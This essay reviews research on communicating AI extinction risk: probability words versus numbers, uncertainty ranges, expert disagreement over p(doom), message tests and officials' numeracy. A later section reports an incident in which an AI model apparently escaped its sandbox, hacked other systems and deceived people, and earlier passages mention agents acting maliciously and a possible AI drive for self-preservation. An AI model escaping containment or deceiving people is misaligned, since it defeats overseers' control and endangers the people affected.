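Research by Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and others has suggested that forecasters whose predictions seem to fail keep more credibility if they used a number, such as "10%", than if they used a word, such as "unlikely", even though the word is harder to pin down. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested this in two experiments and confirmed it for events that were given a low probability but happened anyway.

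If a forecaster calls human extinction unlikely and it happens, nobody will be left to blame them, so only forecasters who warn of extinction can be embarrassed by the outcome. If someone gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and humanity survives, many listeners will remember a false alarm, although a good forecaster's 10% predictions should fail to come true nine times out of ten. Collins and Mandel's confirmed result covers the opposite case, in which an event called unlikely happens, so it doesn't show that giving a number will protect someone who warns about AI.

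Admitting uncertainty about a number might also make people trust the speaker less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments on this with 4,249 people. In the first, people read a number about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. The number appeared alone, with a range, or with a sentence saying that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives their average trust ratings, where higher means more trust.

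| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Giving a range made no significant difference to trust in the number or its source, while stating the uncertainty in a sentence lowered both. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, ranges slightly reduced trust in the number but left trust in the source almost unchanged. Verbal statements of uncertainty reduced both more, but mild words such as "estimated" didn't reduce trust because people didn't register them as a sign of uncertainty.

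The range in the first experiment was narrow, about 5% either side of the unemployment figure. Multipliers for AI are far less certain. Changing one assumption moved the reconstruction of Noetel's 4,000 between 1,500 and 15,000. The third experiment comes closer to that uncertainty. People read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, so the top was nearly 13 times the bottom. Trust in the number did not fall significantly, but it fell by about half a point when people saw the range without the central figure.

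A campaigner could copy the successful version and say "about 4,000 times, with a range from 1,500 to 15,000". That numeric range is probably better for credibility than a verbal caveat such as "could be several times too high or too low".

The result held outside the laboratory, though with smaller uncertainties. When 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article on unemployment, giving a range around the 3.9% rate did not reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. In a survey experiment with 10,519 people on COVID-19 statistics, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but has no effect on trust in its source (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*).

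Ranges may be more divisive when the number is an estimate of danger. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes Branden Johnson's analysis of studies in which people read ranges for environmental health risks. Between 25% and 49% of participants saw the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A small change in average trust can hide both reactions. Environmental health risks are closer to AI risk than unemployment figures are, but they can still eventually be measured, whereas a range around p(doom) would describe disagreement about something nobody has observed.

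### Does skill with numbers help?

People might also distrust a number because it doesn't suit their politics, and skill with numbers could either prevent this or make it worse. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues proposed the second possibility, called motivated numeracy, after giving Americans a table of results to interpret. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The larger numbers make the cream look effective, but 75% of users improved compared with 84% of non-users.

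More numerate people were better at spotting this. When the same kind of table described cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, their advantage was much greater when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the more numerate partisans disagreed more than the less numerate ones. Kahan and colleagues argue that people accept the easy reading if they like it and use their skill to do the arithmetic if they don't.

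The finding hasn't held up well. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand later found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American probability sample. The evidence that numeracy reduces errors such as denominator neglect is stronger than the evidence that it makes partisan errors worse.

Prior beliefs can influence how people read numbers, however skilled they are with them. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's views on climate change and gun laws affected how they interpreted ambiguous numerical ranges. In their own experiment on British migration figures, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures and the civil servants less, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. If AI is similar, sceptics will start with less trust in any estimate, and an honest range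 shouldn't make that worse. Skill with numbers may matter less for p(doom) than for gun laws, because readers can check a table of gun-law results but can't check someone's judgment about extinction.

### Why people rejected the extinction statement

In May 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit. It called for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement compared AI with other dangers but gave no number. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Its follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, reports that 31.2% of a new sample disagreed and sorts their written reasons into themes, with some answers potentially falling under several.

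| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Climate change will kill us much sooner |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments using AI on their own people are the real danger |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take down a text message reliably |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
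| AI has benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace it and use it well |
| AI isn't capable of harm | 5.0% | It has no consciousness or emotions |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | People have watched too many films |

The list doesn't include distrust of the people behind the warning. A few respondents called the fear overblown, but nearly all the themes concern AI itself or its rank among other dangers. Because the survey question was about the statement, some respondents may have been suspicious of the signers' motives without mentioning it. Still, these answers suggest that people can think a warning is exaggerated without thinking that the speaker is dishonest.

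The largest group objected to the comparison. Many mentioned nuclear war or pandemics, and one wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities concluded that comparisons with other major threats might provoke a backlash, but added that someone can reject the comparison and still be just as worried about AI. Noetel's comparison with flying avoids part of this objection, since people don't have to rank AI alongside a cause they care about more. Young people might be especially sensitive to such rankings, because 43.3% of the younger people who disagreed mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older ones.

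The survey dates from 2023, and events since then have weakened some of the objections. Respondents could then describe AI as a program that rewrites information and does what people tell it to. By September 2026, AI agents had acted autonomously and maliciously in several cases, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling the models superhuman in many of their abilities, as Scribner reports. Hubinger's estimate, which covers the next ten years, also weighs against the argument that AI is too far off to worry about.

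The people who wrote "not yet" were right about the AI of 2023, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report still concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. But many of these people seemed to treat the weakness of current systems as reason enough not to act, without considering how long preparations might take. A larger multiplier doesn't answer their objection, because someone who thinks the danger is a century away needs a reason to expect it sooner, and "a million times" doesn't give one.

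### From near zero to 99.99%

Hearing several experts can make each one less credible, because their estimates of p(doom) are so far apart. According to Scribner, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20% and Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any such figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) summarises his view as effectively zero.

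Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why experts disagree about AI risk. Their beliefs formed two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and another that sees future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The less worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems with different aims will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

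Unfamiliarity with AI safety may make people less concerned, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to read about it. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the sample may exaggerate the division if people with strong views were more likely to answer. Even so, the survey suggests that experts give different probabilities mainly because they expect different kinds of machine, so two experts who agreed about every measurement of today's systems could still give 1% and 90%.

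The spread of expert estimates weakens any appeal to a single expert. "A leading scientist says 10%" is poor evidence if a listener can easily find another leading scientist who puts the risk near zero or near 100%. Averaging doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the type of average as well as the choice of experts. Taking LeCun as 0%, Musk as 20%, Yampolskiy as 99.99% and the midpoints for Amodei (17.5%) and Hinton (15%), the mean is about 30% and the median is 17.5%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together and takes the fifth root, is zero because one of them is zero. Five famous people are also not a representative sample of the field.

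Disagreement among experts isn't evidence that the risk is low. Large surveys show that many experts take it seriously and that extreme estimates in either direction are unusual. In an AI Impacts survey cited by Field, roughly 40% of researchers gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. In Field's own survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. An expert can evidently dislike the extreme estimates and still want precautions.

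The range of estimates also weakens a precise multiplier more than it weakens the claim that AI exceeds an accepted limit. Spread evenly over a century, Yampolskiy's 99.99% is about 8.8 million times Russell's looser limit, and Musk's 20% is about 220,000 times that limit. But even a sceptic's 1 in 10,000 exceeds it, as calculated earlier. Only someone who, like LeCun, thinks the risk is close to zero could say that AI meets the limit.

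Hinton said that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling." In the experiments on official statistics, admitting uncertainty in words lowered trust the most. If those results carry over, his remark lowers trust in his figure of 10% to 20% more than trust in Hinton himself. Some listeners may even trust him more because he weakened his own case.

Speakers could also describe AI risk with a central figure and a range, the format that worked in the unemployment experiment. For example, they could say that the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is fast, while individual estimates of p(doom) run from almost zero to above 99%. But the unemployment range spanned a factor of 13, while this one covers nearly every possible answer. Listeners might admire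 the speaker's candour, or they might conclude that the experts don't know.

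## What have tests of AI risk messages found?

Since 2024, a handful of researchers and campaigners have tested warnings about AI itself, rather than about sleep, climate change or unemployment. The tests vary widely in quality. Some compare people's estimates before and after a message, some ask which message people prefer, and at least one measured whether people signed a petition. A message can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. None of the tests changed a number while keeping the rest of the message the same, so they provide only indirect evidence about multipliers.

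### Do arguments raise people's estimates?

The earliest test is an informal 2024 poll that AI Impacts describes in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. AI Impacts wanted to know whether the public would agree with it about which arguments were weak. It polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Respondents estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, will cause human extinction or substantially disempower people. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

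In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer twice. Among those who read a genuine argument, the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. That is small compared with how much their starting estimates differed, which had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. If the percentages apply to all 500 people, about 100 moved up and 75 moved down. If the arguments had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still happen by chance about one time in 15.

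The answer format also mattered. People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People who chose from buttons gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1% to 5%" made low answers seem reasonable.

AI Impacts included a decoy among the eleven arguments. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven, and two genuine arguments did worse at raising risk estimates. Ratings of how compelling a message is are therefore little guide to whether it works. The decoy result also shows that some people will raise their estimates after reading almost anything under an alarming heading, so only the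 part of a genuine argument's effect that exceeds the decoy's should be attributed to the argument itself.

The ranking of the arguments is also fragile, because only about 45 people read each one. One poll participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. In a group of 45, that answer would lower the average estimate by more than half a percentage point.

AI Impacts got a very different result when it printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it, though many who lowered it still called the argument fairly compelling. The sample is small, and these people took part in different rounds from those who saw the arguments alone. But a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about one time in 80, so the evidence for this fall is stronger than the evidence for the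 rise in the largest round.

Outside a poll, people usually see a warning and its rebuttal together, often in the same news story, so the smaller result may be closer to real life. A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply. The reply might cancel the counterargument's effect, or the test might just show that people move toward whoever spoke last.

A much longer exposure had a clearer effect. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that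 89 attendees, about half the audience, gave before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so it can only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer. The 39% who changed their answer is close to the 35% in AI Impacts' largest round, so some of the changes may be the normal variation when people answer the same question twice. The direction of the changes is more informative, since about five in six of those who changed their answer at Harvard moved up, compared with four in seven in the poll.

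Kestin and Soares also asked people how much they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

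All the groups began with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers moved further. The simplest explanation is that the arguments were new to them. The fall among the experts comes from two people and may mean nothing. The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%.

The study had no control group, and the speaker co-wrote it. People who have just spent an hour listening to a warning may feel some pressure to report more worry, even anonymously. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The attendees had chosen to come to a talk on a book with an alarming title, so a random sample of the public might have responded quite differently.

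A short article can also make people say that they have changed their minds. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people spent three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence that used AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a company and has to choose adults to run it. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But people are poor judges of how much a message has changed them. In AI Impacts' largest round, which compared people's actual answers instead of relying on self-reported change, only 20% raised their estimate.

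### "Experts say 5%"

One of AI Impacts' eleven arguments was that experts put substantial credence, for example 5%, on human extinction. It did worst at raising estimates, even worse than the remark about music. This surprised AI Impacts, because people constantly cite expert opinion to justify concern about AI.

A commenter on the poll suggested that the experts' figure lowered participants' estimates because most had already given a probability above 5%. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If everyone moved a tenth of the way from their own answer toward 5%, the average would fall from 24% to 22.1%, a bigger change than the 1.3-point rise that the genuine arguments produced. Someone who started at 2% would rise only to 2.3%, while someone who started at 60% would fall to 54.5%.

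The commenter also thought that people state higher probabilities than they believe, since the world would look different if the typical person really expected a 1-in-9 chance of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of graduates somewhat supports this, because the graduates gave much lower probabilities when asked to answer in the form "1 in X".

AI Impacts published the responses, so someone could test the explanation. If it is right, people who began above 5% should have lowered their answers after reading the expert argument, and people who began below 5% should have raised theirs. High answers tend to fall when people are asked again, so a fair test would compare these readers with people who began at the same level and read the decoy. If people distrust experts, those who began below 5% should not have gone up. If the argument failed because it gives no reason to expect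 a disaster, most people should have kept their answers. But with only about 45 readers, there may be too little data to tell these possibilities apart.

If the commenter is right, several of the best-known p(doom) figures would reassure an audience like this one. Hubinger's 10% is just below the participants' median estimate and less than half their average. In the Harvard audience, where the median was 50% before the talk, even Amodei's 25% would have lowered most people's estimates.

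A multiplier avoids this problem as long as nobody converts it to a probability. A listener who did could well feel relieved. "4,000 times riskier than flying" sounds enormous, but on Noetel's figures it gives each person about a 1-in-190 chance of dying because of AI by 2100. That is about a twentieth of the median estimate in AI Impacts' poll, although the poll also covered disempowerment and had no deadline.

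The public's prior estimates may have risen since 2024, which would make a low figure even more reassuring. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. "Moderate" has no exact percentage, but few people would use the word for a 1 in 20 chance.

Naming the people who are worried doesn't reliably help either. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show which lines they liked. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI,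 had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Engagious doesn't explain the difference. Conservatives may have taken the warnings as marketing, as some people did with Hubinger's. A scientist with nothing to sell might have done better, so the result is better evidence about company leaders than about experts in general.

Campaigners can also cite how many experts agree without saying how likely those experts think a disaster is. Psychologists explain the effect of such messages with the gateway belief model, in which learning that scientists agree changes people's idea of what scientists think, then their own beliefs, and then what they support. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), in the journal *Science Communication*, reports two pre-registered experiments on this model. Consensus messages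 increased perceived consensus, which made people's beliefs more favourable and gave them more hope. This in turn increased their support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness.

Those messages promoted AI that does social good, so we can't assume the result holds for warnings. Hope was one of the two routes to support, and the stronger one among people who thought scientists work together effectively. A message about extinction is more likely to cause worry than hope, and nobody seems to have tested whether a consensus about danger builds support through worry in the same way.

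Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. People then estimated the scientific consensus much more accurately and believed in climate change slightly more, but their support for public action did not directly increase. If AI is similar, citing experts will mostly change what people think experts believe.

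AI campaigners face a further difficulty, because the 97% is a share of scientists and the 5% is a probability. A listener used to hearing "97% of scientists" might take "experts say 5%" to mean that one expert in twenty is worried. More than three-quarters of the AI experts in Field's survey thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That share would probably sound far more alarming than 5%, although an expert could agree that researchers should be concerned and still put the probability at 5%.

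### Extinction against jobs, children and power bills

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Their study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, was a project of the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the strongest and weakest of four randomly chosen messages each time.

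Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction scored lowest overall. Extinction came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

This method, maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate every message highly. But it produces only a ranking, so some message always comes last. The test had no control group that saw no message, so it can't show whether a warning about extinction makes people more willing to act than seeing no message would. It also relies on people's predictions of their own behaviour. It didn't measure belief, so someone who thought extinction quite likely could still have picked a message about children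 as the better reason to write to a representative.

Trippenbach and colleagues' test provides little evidence about numbers. They compared themes and persuasive tactics, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus and telling a vivid story, but the tactics they discuss don't include citing a statistic. The one message quoted in their text, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, contains no number. On the themes of jobs and children, stating the risk worked better than appealing to consensus, which is a second piece of evidence against relying on the authority of experts.

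Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unrelated to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred this from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence for AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which influenced public opinion on nuclear war, another threat to humanity. They attribute its influence to viewers having seen pictures of Hiroshima and, in many cases, remembering the bombed cities of the Second World War. If so, warnings about extinction may fail more because people lack examples than because the danger is so large.

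The 2026 essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, run in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest movements. Participants read about harms from AI, and the lab scored how willing each harm made them to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

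Because the top harm scored exactly 100, the index probably expresses each harm relative to the others. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of readers acted, or that reading about extinction was worse than reading nothing. The lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight groups. If the trial kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people. With a quarter of them signing, two groups would have to differ by about six percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The gap between extinction and the environment is probably real, but smaller gaps in the ranking may be due to chance.

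Extinction came last in both the American and British tests, but much of the rest differed. Jobs came first in the American ranking and did only moderately well in the British trial. Environmental harms came first in the British trial but were not among the six American themes. According to the essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial, and people also responded to harms that were happening now and to concern for others. A multiplier conveys the size of a danger, which the essay does not list among the things that moved people.

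The harm that worries people most may not be the one that makes them act. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, a report on a protest in London, mentions another Social Change Lab result, that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. A researcher would have advised campaigners to talk about weapons after measuring threat, but about the environment after measuring action.

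Warnings about extinction seem to change beliefs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three pre-registered experiments, reported by Neuroscience News, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, such as bias, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which worried people much more than catastrophe did.

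This result is compatible with the two rankings because a headline can make someone more worried about extinction while they remain more willing to sign a petition about something else than one about extinction. Campaigners therefore have some reason to talk about extinction if they want people to take it seriously, but reason to choose another subject if they want signatures. Hoes and Gilardi's finding also removes one argument against raising both subjects, since worry about one danger didn't reduce worry about the other.

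Trippenbach and colleagues propose a way to connect the two aims. Public anger about a present harm could lead to laws on safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could also help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that the process could stall at something narrow, such as age limits for chatbots, or provoke organised opposition. None of the message tests followed people long enough to show whether someone who signs a petition about jobs or power bills later supports limits on superintelligence.

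Warnings about nearer harms are also easier for opponents to answer. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 2,142 Americans in which the message described AI's effect on the environment as either positive or negative. The positive message made people more optimistic and more favourable to subsidies for AI. It also reduced support for the kind of regulation campaigners want, even though the environment was the most effective subject in the British trial.

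Comparisons of real campaigns are unreliable. The essay contrasts the roughly 300 people who joined PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a march, and the petitioners were defending their own town. The essay also states, citing Seismic's survey of five countries, that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that this concern held steady at around 60%. The two accounts must be based on different questions, so neither figure can show whether three years of extinction warnings have worked.

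### An incident in place of a forecast

In its second round of focus groups, in August 2026, Engagious replaced the three executives with a story about an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

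Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also admitted that the risks sound like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator*. Any of these changes could have made the second script more convincing. Engagious does not report the number of participants or the dial scores, and people in a focus group hear one another's reactions. The result is worth testing in an experiment, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

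Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low overall. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had been using a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the search data as illustrative, since searches are volatile and may not lead to lasting action.

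They explain the pattern with the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. The heuristic is also a reason for caution, because one vivid incident can raise someone's estimate of a danger far more than it should, even though a single case is little evidence of how often such cases happen. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that a model can escape its controls and deceive people, but it doesn't measure the chance that AI will kill everyone. Someone who hears the story still has to decide how much it should change their estimate of that chance.

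Explaining how a disaster might happen can also help, and some explanations work better than others. In AI Impacts' poll, the arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand: people with much more power making choices that others would find catastrophic, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous tools, and events moving too fast for anyone to respond. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent, such as a second intelligent species, came next. The groups were too small to trust the exact order, but the pattern fits the finding that autonomous weapons make people see AI as a threat.

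People may find it easier to believe that humans will misuse AI than that AI will act on its own. If so, the Hugging Face incident could have been persuasive because it was an example of AI acting on its own. Conservatives who heard the executives' warnings had to take that possibility on trust.

Making people believe in a catastrophe may add little to their support for AI policies. In Engagious' first round, participants supported six policies, including mandatory reports of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. In Noetel's survey, 80% of Australians already backed a ten-year delay. When support is this high without a multiplier, adding one can't increase it much, though it might still affect how much people care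 about the issue compared with others.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have told one group that the risk from AI is 1% and another that it is 10%, or compared "4,000 times riskier than flying" with the same warning without a number. The table shows what the main tests varied instead.

| Test | Participants | What differed | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
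| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans | The argument, and whether counterarguments came with it | Probability of extinction or disempowerment, before and after |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at one event | Nothing, since everyone attended the same event | Probability of extinction or disempowerment, before and after |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | The theme and the persuasive tactic | Which message people thought would make them act |
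| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in the US and Britain | Whether headlines described catastrophe, present harms or benefits | Concern about each kind of risk |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | The harm that people read about | Willingness to act, including signing a petition |
| Engagious | Focus groups of unreported size | The whole script, between one round and the next | Dial ratings and discussion |

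The expert argument that AI Impacts tested comes closest to a test of a number, but the result doesn't isolate the number's effect. The argument gave a probability, relied on expert authority, and didn't explain how a disaster might happen, and any of these could be why it came last. The commenter's explanation is the most relevant to multipliers because it implies that the argument would have done better with a higher figure, but AI Impacts tested only one.

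The tests also provide little evidence about how long any effect lasts. Participants in AI Impacts' poll gave their second answer minutes after their first, and the Harvard audience gave theirs at the end of the same event. A week later, someone may have forgotten the argument but remember "a million times", or remember only the Hugging Face story. Campaigners who want to influence an election or a law need to know what people will remember.

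The tests give some reason to prefer a real incident to a warning from company leaders, and fairly good reason to lead with nearer harms when the aim is to get signatures. But they have not compared an incident or a nearer harm with a multiplier, so they don't support the advice to drop the numbers and tell a story. A message could also easily combine a multiplier with either one.

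## Do numbers move officials differently from the public?

Researchers have tested AI warnings on the public, but legislators, civil servants and security officials will write any rules that follow. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which officials read different figures for the risk of extinction from AI. Researchers have tested how well officials handle numbers in general, and how they respond to probabilities in security decisions and to the scale of public programmes. The only evidence of how they respond to AI extinction figures is testimony, most of it from Washington in September 2026.

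### Two heads in a row

In late 2011, the polling company Ipsos MORI asked 97 British members of parliament (MPs) for the probability of getting two heads from two spins of a coin. The answer is half of a half, or 25%, and 40% of the MPs chose it. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*, 45% chose 50%.

The society commissioned a repeat a decade later, and 101 MPs answered online between November 2021 and January 2022. Of these, 52% were right and 32% said 50%. Masters, in *Behind the numbers*, calculates that the true change could be between a fall of one percentage point and a rise of 24, so MPs probably improved but may not have. Any improvement may partly reflect the change from a face-to-face survey to an online form, which let MPs take longer over the sum or ask somebody.

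In December 2021 the Royal Statistical Society also put the new questions to 2,001 British adults. The table combines the results with those in the society's *Heads or tails?* (2022).

| Question | Answer | MPs correct | Public correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the chance of two heads from two tosses? | 25% | 52% | 25% |
| What is the mean of the die rolls 1, 3, 4, 1 and 6? | 3 | 64% | 25% |
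| What is the mode of the same rolls? | 1 | 63% | 23% |
| A test wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 uninfected people. You test positive. What is the chance that you have the virus? | Not enough information | 16% | 15% |

MPs did more than twice as well as the public on the arithmetic, probably in part because far more of them have degrees. They had no real advantage on the last question, which tests whether people notice that it doesn't say how common the virus is. If the test catches every infection, a positive result means about a 9% chance of infection when 1 person in 10,000 has the virus, and about a 99% chance when 1 in 10 has it. Neither group beat the roughly 17% expected from choosing at random among the six answers, which included "don't know".

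A multiplier also leaves out a number, the accepted risk, and the answers to this one survey question suggest that skill at sums may not help MPs much in noticing that it is missing. MPs may also be less willing than the public to admit confusion. About 64% of the public said they didn't know the answer to the question about die rolls, and Sophie Carr, a vice-president of the society, thought the public were more comfortable than MPs with saying so. Someone who won't admit confusion is unlikely to ask what the accepted risk is.

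### The same assessment in words and in numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, President Kennedy asked America's military chiefs whether the plan to land in Cuba would work. They thought it had about a 30% chance, but wrote in their report that it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy allegedly took this as encouragement. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said they had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good" (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

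Intelligence agencies went on using words rather than numbers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, cite a review of 379 declassified American intelligence estimates from 1964 to 1994, in which only 4% of the key judgments used numbers. Defenders of words argue, as critics of p(doom) do, that a number makes guesswork look scientific and could mislead the people who have to act on it.

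*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national security professionals read probability assessments in either words or numbers. Contrary to conventional wisdom, those who read numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather more information first. One possible reason is that "70% likely to succeed" implies a 30% chance of failure, which "likely to succeed" leaves unstated.

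The effect reversed, in a sense, when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves. Friedman and colleagues found that giving an estimate as a number magnified overconfidence, particularly among those who were worst at the task. Training may correct this. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that they were too sure of their judgments and that two minutes of training significantly improved them. Someone briefing officials about AI would therefore do better to give them an estimate than to ask for their own p(doom), which they may defend more firmly than it deserves.

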